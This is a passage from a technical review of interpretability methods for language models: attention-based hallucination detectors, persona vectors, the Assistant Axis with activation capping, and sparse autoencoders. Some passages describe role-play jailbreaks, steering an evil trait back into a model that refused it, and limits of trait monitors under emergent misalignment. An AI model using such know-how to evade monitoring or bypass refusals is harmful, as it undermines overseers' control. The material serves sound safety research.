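| Maximum weight | Mean, standard deviation, maximum | The heads fix on one token; for the standard deviation, they do so unevenly over the answer |
| Effective support | Minimum | Attention is never very narrow, even at its narrowest |
| Normalized entropy | Mean, standard deviation | Attention is evenly spread; for the standard deviation, the spread varies over the answer |
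| Weight on the first token | Mean | Much of the attention goes to the usual sink |

The selection removed all four versions of the lookback ratio. Six of the seven remaining numbers would stay the same if the weights within each row were shuffled, and the seventh concerns a token with no content of its own. The summary therefore describes how concentrated attention is but contains almost no information about whether it falls on the source, which was the original idea. The lookback ratio may still be useful, because the researchers made the selection only once, with Qwen3-4B on about 2,000 training examples from the TRIVIA+ benchmark, and elimination also removes good features that overlap with others.

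### Seven statistics against 64 components

For comparison, the researchers built two larger summaries with PCA. One takes the biggest sink values from every head and compresses them into 64 components. The other does the same for the hidden states, meaning the residual stream at one middle layer. They trained a separate linear classifier for each summary, model size and dataset. The scores are F1 on answers that they held out from training:

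| Dataset | Features | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth QA | Seven statistics | 0.573 | 0.567 | 0.503 | 0.550 |
| | 64 sink components | 0.593 | 0.577 | 0.583 | 0.592 |
| | 64 hidden-state components | 0.557 | 0.559 | 0.566 | 0.557 |
| HaluBench | Seven statistics | 0.615 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.637 |
| | 64 sink components | 0.727 | 0.718 | 0.769 | 0.768 |
| | 64 hidden-state components | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
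| TRIVIA+ | Seven statistics | 0.531 | 0.524 | 0.545 | 0.527 |
| | 64 sink components | 0.631 | 0.634 | 0.616 | 0.656 |
| | 64 hidden-state components | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.670 |

The sink components were more accurate than the seven statistics in all 12 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.14, but the statistics are easier to understand. A person can explain "the smallest effective support in the answer" in a sentence, which is hard to do for a component that mixes sink values from more than a thousand heads.

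The comparison doesn't show that readability itself caused the loss, because the larger summary has nine times as many inputs, covers every head instead of at most 32, and uses a different statistic. Individual sink values are easy to explain before PCA mixes them. An L1-regularized classifier on those values, like the one Binkowski and colleagues used for analysis, might keep much of the accuracy with a few dozen named heads, but Volodichev and colleagues didn't test this.

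The other two summaries perform better with larger models on HaluBench and, less consistently, on TRIVIA+, but the seven statistics improve little. On RAGTruth QA, the seven statistics perform best with the smallest model.

They can still be useful when added to the hidden states. On RAGTruth QA with the 0.6B model, adding them raises F1 from 0.557 to 0.637, slightly above the 0.623 of Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of nine models that the researchers prompted to judge the same answers directly. But F1 depends on the chosen threshold, and Qwen3.5-9B ranks the RAGTruth answers better, with an AUROC of 0.91 against at most 0.88 for any of the classifiers.

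### What the answer gives away by itself

An F1 of 0.63 on HaluBench is barely better than the score from flagging every answer as a hallucination. Of the 904 test answers, 409 contain hallucinations, so a detector that flags everything catches all of them and is right 45% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.62. The seven statistics score between 0.615 and 0.639.

The word-frequency classifier given only the answer scores 0.642 on HaluBench, higher than the seven statistics at any model size. On TRIVIA+ it scores 0.529, within the statistics' range of 0.524 to 0.545. The statistics clearly improve on the answer alone only on RAGTruth QA, where they score at least 0.503 and the best score from the answer's text or length is 0.426.

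These HaluBench figures come from the filtered version of the dataset. The classifier's AUROC of 0.84 on the original was mostly due to HaluEval, the source of 10,000 of the 14,900 answers. HaluEval's correct answers are usually short names, and its hallucinated ones are usually full sentences. Counting the words in an answer gives an AUROC of 0.97 on those 10,000. The researchers therefore kept equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers at each length, which left 1,108 answers and reduced the AUROC of word counts to 0.50.

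Wang, Lee and Zheng (2025), in *A Novel Differential Feature Learning for Effective Hallucination Detection and Classification*, trained two copies of the small language model RoBERTa to detect hallucinations. They report 98.6% accuracy on HaluEval's question-answering set with only 1% of the feature dimensions, and conclude that hallucination signals are highly concentrated. But a feature that tracks answer length would also be concentrated in a few dimensions and would do nearly as well. Their result needs to be tested on answers of matched length before it is good evidence about hallucination.

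### When PCA improves a classifier

PCA can make features less readable, as the 64-component summaries show, but compression doesn't have to make them less accurate. *EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) trained hallucination detectors on the hidden states of models that answer questions about images. It compared the full hidden states with PCA-reduced versions as wide as a single head's output. For the best layer, AUROC on the CRAG-MM benchmark rose from 0.755 to 0.857 with Llama-3.2-11B, from 0.775 to 0.863 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.721 to 0.818 with Pixtral-12B.

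They suggest that the full vectors have too many dimensions for the available data. The hidden states have 3,584 or 4,096 entries, while 80% of CRAG-MM provides only about 3,100 training answers. With more inputs than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even shuffled ones, so it may learn patterns that exist only in that sample. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can remove most of the dimensions without fitting to the labels.

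This explanation is plausible, but the study's other benchmark doesn't clearly support it. MMMU-Pro has fewer than half as many training answers as CRAG-MM, so overfitting should be worse and PCA should help more. Instead, the gains are smaller, at 0.04 to 0.08 compared with 0.09 to 0.10 on CRAG-MM. Scores on MMMU-Pro vary a lot between runs, so this difference may be noise. Miyazato and colleagues didn't vary the amount of training data, which would have tested the explanation directly.

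PCA can also discard the signal, so the number of components is best chosen using validation data. Volodichev and colleagues did this for their hidden states, trying 16 to 512 components and no compression before settling on 64.

### Signals that change direction

All the F1 scores above come from classifiers trained and tested on the same dataset. A readable statistic should also work on other datasets. If a low lookback ratio means that an answer ignores the source, it should mean the same for medical or financial questions.

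Volodichev and colleagues tested this with five published detectors on HaluBench's six sources, using Qwen3-8B. Their simplified version of Lookback Lens averages the ratio over at most ten heads. When they chose the heads using RAGTruth, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.88 on other RAGTruth answers. When they chose the heads using questions about Covid research, it scored 0.31 on RAGTruth. This is much worse than guessing, which would score 0.5, so the ratio still carried information but in the opposite direction. Averaged over all choices of source, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.51 on the other five.

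Some detectors transferred better. INTRYGUE combines the sink values of induction heads with the uncertainty of the next-token probabilities, and it lost almost nothing on average when the researchers fitted it on a different source. Yet it scored only 0.38 to 0.41 on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, because its direction is wrong for that source. Each test had only 138 to 166 examples, so small differences mean little, but this reversal appeared with every choice of fitting data.

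The same problem occurs in models that process images. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divided each head's attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the words the model had already produced. For individual heads, inventing an object could be associated with either more or less attention to the image. The overall direction of the association flipped between writing captions and answering yes-or-no questions about the same 500 images.

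They also compared classifiers that keep every head separate with classifiers that use one average per layer. Averaging lowered the AUROC in every setting, with the largest loss on captions. Averaging can lose information because opposite changes in different heads cancel out. For example, if one head's attention to the image drops from 0.40 to 0.30 during a hallucination while another's rises from 0.10 to 0.20, their average stays at 0.25. The seven statistics also average across heads whenever they use more than one.

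Although the direction of the signal is unstable, each head's normal behaviour is repeatable. The researchers calculated every head's average split among the four sources on correct tokens, separately for two halves of the data. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.9999 in every setting. Heads differ enormously from one another and an average over many tokens has little noise, which makes such a high correlation less surprising. The result shows stability across samples from one model and one task, but not that a head would keep the same average on a different task.

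The more useful test measured how far each head deviated from its normal behavior. If a head usually gives the image 0.40 of its attention, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then 0.25 is a deviation of −3 standard deviations. The researchers picked the 10% of heads with the strongest deviations during hallucinations in one half of the data. In the other half, those heads accounted for 21–33% of the total squared deviation, compared with 10–12% by chance. So hallucinations repeatedly disturb particular heads, but no short list of heads accounts for most of the disturbance.

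The final detector uses deviations from all heads, with up to nearly 5,000 inputs, and reaches an average AUROC of 0.93 over six models and four benchmarks. Each input is clearly defined, but nobody can take in 5,000 at once. The seven statistics are easier to understand but leave out much of the information.

Differences between models add to the difficulty. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) compared correct and hallucinated answers from four text models. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention was more spread out during hallucinations. Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B showed almost no such change. Instead, most of their heads put more weight on the current token. Someone who learned from LLaMA to treat scattered attention as a warning sign would miss the typical pattern in Phi-4.

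Even within one classifier, the sign of a statistic's weight can mislead. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (More and Pawar, 2026) studied wrong answers to maths problems in two small Qwen models. Its features, based on entropy averaged over heads, reached AUROCs of only 0.66 to 0.70. High maximum entropy counted towards an error, while high mean entropy counted against one. These opposite signs needn't reflect two mechanisms, because a linear classifier often gives opposite signs to two features that overlap heavily, which lets it use the difference between them.

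### Reading a head from its parameters

All these statistics describe where a head's attention goes, but not which property of a token attracts it, and the classifiers built on them need labeled hallucinations. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) starts from the head's parameters instead and requires no labels.

A head computes its score for a pair of tokens from their residual-stream vectors, $r$ for the current token and $s$ for the token it may attend to. Leaving aside scaling and position, the score is $r^\top \Omega s$, where $\Omega$ combines the matrices that produce queries and keys. A standard method called singular value decomposition rewrites this as a sum:

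$$r^\top \Omega s = \sum_k \sigma_k \,(r \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot s)$$

Each term has a direction $u_k$ for the current token, a matching direction $v_k$ for the other token, and a strength $\sigma_k$. Suppose a head has strengths of 5 and 1. The current token projects to 0.8 and 0.1 on the two $u$ directions, and the other token projects to 0.9 and 0.2 on the two $v$ directions. The terms are 5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.6 and 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Nearly the whole score comes from the first term, so an explanation of why the head attended to that token can start with just $u_1$ and $v_1$.

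Such directions may not mean anything, so Franco and colleagues tested them in a toy network where the true features are known. They added an attention head to the kind of network that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition, and trained the head to attend whenever one feature was present in the current token and another in the earlier one. The strongest pair of singular vectors lined up with those two features. The result also held with 20 feature pairs at once. They prove that the match is exact for a single pair if the features spread equally in all directions, and approximate if the overlap between features is small enough.

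Nobody knows the true features in real models, so the researchers couldn't check directly whether singular vectors match them. If they do match, a few terms should account for most of a score, as in the example above. The researchers report this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older open models. The evidence is indirect, because a few terms could account for most of a score even if people can't interpret their directions.

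The method also produces many candidates. Queries and keys in Qwen3-8B have 128 dimensions, so each head has up to 128 pairs of directions. The model's 1,152 heads therefore have up to 147,456 pairs in total, the same as the number of residual stream values for each token.

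## Persona directions that reduce a layer to one axis

Singular vectors supply thousands of directions whose meaning nobody knows in advance. Persona researchers instead name a character trait first, such as sycophancy, and then look for one direction in the residual stream that tracks it. If this works, it reduces the 4,096 numbers that represent a token at one layer of Qwen3-8B to a single score.

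### Subtracting one average from another

Researchers usually find such a direction by taking a difference of means. Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues used this method to build Anthropic's persona vectors in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) follow the same protocol with small changes in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. For the trait "evil", they write one set of instructions that asks for an evil character and another that asks for a harmless one. They combine 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction and collect the responses. A second model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence, and they discard responses that fall short on either score. For each remaining response, they average the residual stream at one layer over all the response's tokens. They then average these results within each group and subtract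 the harmless mean from the evil mean to get the direction.

Here is the calculation for a layer of three numbers, with two responses in each group:

| Group | First response | Second response | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | (5, 1, 6) | (3, 3, 6) | (4, 2, 6) |
| Harmless | (0, 2, 3) | (2, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |

Subtracting the harmless mean from the evil mean gives (3, 0, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The evil mean projects to 7.2 on this direction and the harmless mean to 2.2. A new response with the average activation (2, 7, 3) projects to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, which is 28% of the way from harmless to evil.

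The second number drops out because its average is the same in both groups. This is why researchers ask the same questions under both instructions: the topics are then roughly the same in both groups, so the subtraction removes them. The subtraction can't remove other differences that accompany the trait. If the evil answers are also shorter and blunter, the vector partly measures length and bluntness. The projection also misses that the new response is unusual: its second number is 7, while no example went above 3, but the projection would be 3.6 whatever that number was.

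The researcher also has to pick a layer, often by steering the model at several layers and keeping the one where the trait becomes strongest. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that this was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

### Persona vectors under test

Chen and colleagues worked with vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can project a model's activations onto one of these vectors to monitor a trait, or use the vector to steer the model away from a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) credit Chen and colleagues with showing that the projections can detect changes in behaviour after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues also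 proposed steering during training to prevent such changes.

However, a projection that rises during fine-tuning doesn't identify the trait that changed. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the vectors moved together during fine-tuning. Suppose the unit vectors for evil and sycophancy have a cosine of 0.4. If a model moves 5 units along the evil vector, its projection onto the sycophancy vector rises by 2, even if the model flatters users no more than before. The overlap can be much smaller, as in Llama-3.1-8B, where *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.09 between vectors for the Big Five personality traits.

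Zeng and colleagues extended the method to 53 traits. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 out of 100 without steering and gained at least 10 points at full strength. In Qwen3-8B 28 traits were steerable, and in gpt-oss-20b 18 were, with hyperbole gaining the most in both. Nearly all the others already scored 70 or more and barely moved, including all nine traits for AI agents, such as resourcefulness. The researchers conclude that steering mainly brings out behaviour that differs from the model's trained defaults. The small gains among high-scoring traits must be partly a ceiling effect, since a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points. Steering those traits downwards would have been a better test, but the study didn't do this systematically.

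It also has no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran random and shuffled controls, but only for four traits.

A model may still be capable of a behaviour when extracting a vector for it fails. The model gpt-oss-20b refused to play an evil character, which left Zeng and colleagues with no evil responses to average. They instead extracted the vector from a version fine-tuned to put completing the task ahead of honesty and consent, and added it to the original model. The original model's average evil score then reached 62 at the best layer, with wide variation between responses.

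Traits also interfere with each other, so their vectors don't act as independent controls. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at a time, and in 40 of 171 pairs both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when steered alone.

Steering can fail on individual inputs even when its average effect looks good. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering shifted 29–43% of samples in the opposite direction from the one intended, depending on the wording of the training prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between individual positive and negative examples pointed the same way. When those differences scatter, their average represents most of them poorly. Braun suggests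 that many behaviours don't lie along a straight line.

His seven types of prompt also produced clearly different directions for the same behaviour, and these steered the model about equally well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found similar variation over the course of training. Vectors they extracted from OLMo-3-7B, an open model, after only 0.22% of its pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. Yet these vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, which means that they shared about 9% of their squared length. Since different directions can have the same effect, it is safer to speak of "a direction that makes the model more evil" than of "the evil direction".

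### From one trait to a space of characters

Persona vectors require someone to choose the trait. Lu and colleagues instead used PCA to find the direction along which a large set of characters differ most. With help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and bards. Three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered 240 questions under five different instructions per role, giving 1,200 responses for each role. A judge model removed the responses that didn't play the role and sorted the rest into those that fully played it and those in which the model still called itself an AI. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations from these two groups separately, which gave them 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

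PCA needed 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to capture 70% of the variance among these vectors. The first component had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and reviewer at the other. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components matched less well, and the third component in Gemma was almost unrelated to the third in the other two models.

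Lu and colleagues then projected each model's default character, the helpful assistant, onto the components. It landed almost at the edge of the first component, with only 3% of the range of roles beyond it, but well inside the range on the next nine. They concluded that the first component roughly measures how much a character resembles the default assistant.

Most of the paper's experiments used a difference of means instead of this component. This version of the Assistant Axis is the average default activation minus the average activation of all fully played roles. Its cosine with the first component was at least 0.71 at the middle layer, so the two are related but far from identical. The paper recommends the difference of means because the first component may not have the same meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the paper's three models, the first component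 did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest.

### Drift, and a limit on it

Lu and colleagues tested whether models stay in character by having other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The projection stayed close to the assistant's usual range during coding help but fell during therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The latest user message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in the next response's projection, but only about 10% of the variation in how much the projection changed from the previous response. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because the projection seems to depend more on the current message than on a gradual shift that continues regardless of what the user says.

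*ContextEcho* (2026) limits the reassuring result for coding. It tested 23 models as coding agents in much longer sessions, and some drifted substantially from their usual manner. Compacting the conversation history didn't reliably reset them. The benchmark measures behaviour, so it can't show whether activations moved along the Assistant Axis.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the projection predicts harmful answers. They began 2,750 conversations with various roles and followed each with harmful requests. The projection during the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, explaining 15–27% of the variance. Responses near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. Farther from that end, harmfulness depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally distant from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

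The researchers limited the movement with a method they call activation capping. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection they allow, the rule is:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

With $\tau$ = 4, an activation that projects to 2.5 moves 1.5 units along the axis to 4. One that projects to 6 doesn't change, whereas ordinary steering would have shifted both.

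The researchers capped 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, and set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections from their role-play data. The test jailbreaks told the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of other abilities. The jailbreaks originally worked 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave a rate of about 26–35%. The researchers also chose the best setting after trying many on these benchmarks, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on new prompts.

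Still, the intervention supports their reading of the axis. Capping it should not have changed the behaviour so much if the axis only sorted the roles by a property the model doesn't use. Capping the first principal component instead also helped, but less.

### Who names the axis

PCA returns a list of numbers for each component, and the researcher has to name the component. Lu and colleagues chose names by looking at the roles at either end, and they put question marks after their labels for the third component, such as "Passionate ↔ Robotic?" in Llama. They acknowledge that researchers would need steering experiments to be confident about what the other components mean.

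The sign of the direction is also arbitrary. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) lie on the same line and capture the same variance, so a rerun may put the assistant at the other end. A difference of means avoids this because the researcher chooses which average to subtract.

A bigger problem is that the choice of roles determines the first principal component. Suppose a model represents formality and warmth as two perpendicular directions, and a researcher picks roles that lie 3 units either side of the average in formality and 1 unit either side in warmth. The variances are 9 and 1, so the first component is formality, which accounts for 90% of the total variance. If the researcher instead picked equally formal roles that differed mainly in warmth, the first component would be warmth, even though the model had not changed.

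Published results vary in this way. When Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 240 traits in place of roles, the first component ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used 385 trait directions and found that the first component was competence, with 37% of the variance, and the second was warmth, with 22%. This result closely resembles a map that psychologists made from human judgments in 1968. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), the personas include refusing, frustrated and emoji-loving ones, and the first component runs from refusal to frustration. These papers also used different models, but Lu and colleagues' three models agreed strongly with each other, which suggests that the choice of examples explains much of the difference.

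A persona direction can also have side effects that its name doesn't suggest. *Persona Non Grata* found that the conscientiousness vector in Llama-3.1-8B points away from the refusal direction more than any other Big Five vector does. Steering towards conscientiousness would therefore push the model away from refusing. The paper treats this as a finding about that one model.

One way to test an axis's name is to leave some roles out of the PCA and check whether they land where the name predicts. Lu and colleagues didn't do this, and the 50 roles in their main steering test came from the same list, though the default assistant and the later conversations were new material. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) ran PCA on 8 deceptive personas, 7 honest ones and a default assistant in Llama 3.2-3B, then used the first component to detect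 deception in five datasets they hadn't used to build it. They did the same for sycophancy, and both axes carried over to some extent. Probes trained on the first three components also transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on full activations, although they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

### Large numbers and smooth curves

PCA can also go wrong before anyone names its components. It finds the directions of greatest variance, and a few entries of an activation vector may vary far more than the rest. If one entry has a variance of 100 and each of 99 others has a variance of 0.5, that one entry accounts for two-thirds of the total variance. The first component will mostly copy it, whether or not it matters for the model's computation. Dividing every entry by its standard deviation gives them all equal weight, but it also amplifies entries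 that contain little but noise.

Lu and colleagues say that they standardized their role vectors, but they only subtracted the mean. This removes entries that are large and constant across roles, but not ones that are large and variable. The formula for persona vectors doesn't rescale entries either, so one that varies widely can dominate a difference of means in the same way. The first persona component ranks hundreds of roles in nearly the same order in three separately trained models, and I think an accidental outlier is fairly unlikely to produce that agreement. The number of components is less certain. A model may seem to need only four because a few entries dominate.

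PCA can also mislead when data are ordered in time. Shinn (2023) showed that it can produce wave-like patterns, which he called phantom oscillations, from data that contain no waves. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, conclude more generally that PCA optimizes a particular statistic, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

A random walk illustrates the problem. At every step, each entry in a vector of thousands changes by a small random amount. Neighbouring points are similar, so the largest contrast is between the beginning and the end, and the next largest is between the middle and the two ends. In a long walk, the first principal component follows half a cosine wave and captures 6/π², or about 61%, of the variance. The second follows a full wave and captures about 15%. Plotted against each other, the two components form an arch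 that looks like a progression through distinct stages, even though every step was random.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a technique closely related to PCA to plot persona vectors from successive pretraining checkpoints, and saw each trait follow a coherent path. Slow random change would also produce smooth paths, so their steering results are much better evidence that early vectors already carry the trait. The Assistant Axis doesn't have this problem with smooth paths, because its roles have no order in time and its curves for conversations are projections onto an axis that the researchers had already fixed.

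Both of the original studies used interventions to test whether a direction is more than a pattern in the data. Chen and colleagues steered along their vectors, and Lu and colleagues both steered and capped activations. Researchers still need random directions for comparison, and a successful intervention doesn't show that the chosen name fully describes the direction.

### Traits that don't fit on a line

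Even a sound axis discards nearly all the other information in a layer. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, Lu and colleagues found that their persona components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. They think the rest probably reflects content and syntax, which a summary of character should leave out. Losing the difference between the angel and the demon is more serious, because that difference is about character.

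Sycophancy also seems to need more than one direction. Mahadik and Skapars found that their five sycophancy datasets formed two groups, with probes working well within each group but poorly across them. If, for example, one group involved agreeing with false claims and the other validating someone's feelings, a single score would mix them up. They caution that such groups might be an artefact of how they built the axis. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) reports a similar spread for neurons linked to personality in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Within a single personality domain, activation patterns in different situations could differ about as much as those of quite different personalities.

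*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* gives each persona several directions instead of one. In iterative nullspace projection, a researcher trains a probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats. The extra directions keep information that the first one misses, but each trait then has several numbers, and the later ones are harder to name.

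Fine-tuning can also change the number of directions that matter. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures this with the participation ratio, which uses the same formula as effective support in attention but applies it to each component's share of the variance. Variances of 5, 5 and 0 give a ratio of 2, and variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 1.22. After fine-tuning on insecure code, a Qwen3 model had fewer effective directions among its personas, especially near the output. Each condition had only one training run, so another run might give a different result. A monitor that tracks only the average position on the Assistant Axis could miss such a change, because the personas can move closer together while their average stays the same.

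## Sparse autoencoders that rewrite a layer as a few active features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps much more of a layer's activation than a persona axis, which reduces it to one number. The SAE rewrites the activation vector as a short list of active features, from which it can approximately rebuild the whole vector. Researchers train the SAE on activations from ordinary text without choosing the features in advance, then try to find out what each feature means.

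### Encoding and rebuilding one vector

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic design with three formulas:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant for each feature and sets negative values to zero. The result, $h$, has one value per feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds up the products to rebuild $x$. The loss is the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of all feature values weighted by $\lambda$. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise tiny values combined with very long directions could rebuild $x$ with almost no penalty.

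In a small example, a layer's activation is the three numbers $x$ = (3, 4, 1), and the dictionary has four features. The encoder's constant is −0.2 for every feature, and the decoder's constants are zero.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Result for $x$ | After ReLU | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (−2, 1, 0) | −2.2 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0, 0, 1) |
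| 4 | (0, 1.25, 0) | 4.8 | 4.8 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

The decoder computes 0.8 × (0, 0, 1) + 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.88, 3.84, 0.8), which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.08. With $\lambda$ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 5.6 = 2.24, so the loss is 2.32.

Features 1, 2 and 3 could rebuild the vector perfectly with the values 3, 4 and 1, but the penalty alone would be 3.2. Training therefore favours feature 4, which covers the first two numbers at once. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the values of features 3 and 4. A perfect rebuild needs the values 1 and 5, but slightly smaller values give a lower loss.

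### Other ways to limit the list

Several newer designs limit how many features are active without penalizing large values. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero.

BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ features per token, but selects them across the whole training batch. Suppose $k$ is 2, one token has the feature values 9, 7 and 6, and another has 4, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first token and 4 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one.

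JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. If the threshold is 2, a value of 1.9 becomes 0, while a value of 5 stays at 5.

Matryoshka autoencoders change the loss instead. The first part of the dictionary has to rebuild the activation by itself, and so does a larger part that includes the first. This encourages the earliest features to be broad and leaves the details to later ones. Karvonen and colleagues combined this loss with BatchTopK.

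Seven designs were compared by how well each rebuilt activations with the same number of active features. Below 100 active features per token, BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK and JumpReLU. Matryoshka ranked lower, and the basic ReLU design came last. Between 100 and 500, most designs did about equally well.

### How a larger dictionary can compress

The Qwen-Scope dictionary for one layer of Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features, sixteen times as many as the layer has numbers, but it can still shorten the record for each token because few features are active at once. At 16 bits per number, the layer's 4,096 numbers take up 65,536 bits. If only 50 features are active, the record needs just their positions in the dictionary and their values. Each position and each value takes 16 bits, so the record is 50 × 32 = 1,600 bits long, or about 2% of the original.

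The directions take up far more space, about 268 million numbers (65,536 × 4,096), but they are the same for every token.

A short list of features can still be a poor summary. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could in theory contain a separate entry for each activation. It would rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature per token, but these summaries would explain nothing.

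### From 512 neurons to whole model families

The autoencoder in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. One of the neurons fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The features included separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A human evaluator who did not know which were neurons and which were features rated the features as much easier to interpret.

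In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, reports that the dictionaries had up to 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held that feature at a high value, Claude talked only about the bridge and claimed to be it. Grindrod cautions that a feature usually has to be raised above its normal range to have a noticeable effect, and that this often reduces the output to nonsense or repetition. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can influence the output, but not how the model uses it at normal values.

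Researchers outside the large companies can now download dictionaries for many open models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They used Matryoshka training, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. *Gemma Scope 2* also includes transcoders, which predict a sub-layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. *Qwen-Scope* provides 14 groups of autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

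Most of the dictionaries discussed here describe the residual stream, but Gemma Scope 2 also covers the attention heads and the MLP. A dictionary for attention outputs describes the information that the heads copied, which attention statistics such as maximum weight and entropy leave out. According to Grindrod, covering a whole model takes three dictionaries per layer, one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Qwen3-8B would need 108 dictionaries, and the same feature could appear in many of them.

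### How features get their labels

As with neurons, a language model usually writes a feature's label after seeing texts that activate it. In SAEBench, a judge model then uses the label to predict which texts in a new set activate the feature. The set mixes activating texts with random ones, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

Scores are typically above 0.8. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, scored three kinds of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, and all three averaged 0.83. The standard deviation was about 0.16, so many labels can be poor even when the average is good. The three autoencoders also differed clearly in how well they captured the topic of a text despite their equal averages, so the score is a poor measure of what a dictionary contains.

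The judge only has to tell texts that activate the feature from random ones, so the label "sports injuries" will score well even for a feature that fires only for knee injuries. The test also ignores how strongly a feature fires and how it affects the model's output. And a high score doesn't show that the feature would appear again in another training run, or even that the language model had learned anything, since untrained networks can also produce readable features.

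Labels can also be wrong because the labeling model misreads its prompt. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model. For each feature, the prompt included the 16 texts with the strongest activations, with the active token in double angle brackets. Several labels mention these brackets, including one that describes short command words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The labeling model probably treated the researchers' marks as part of the text.

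### A label for "growing"

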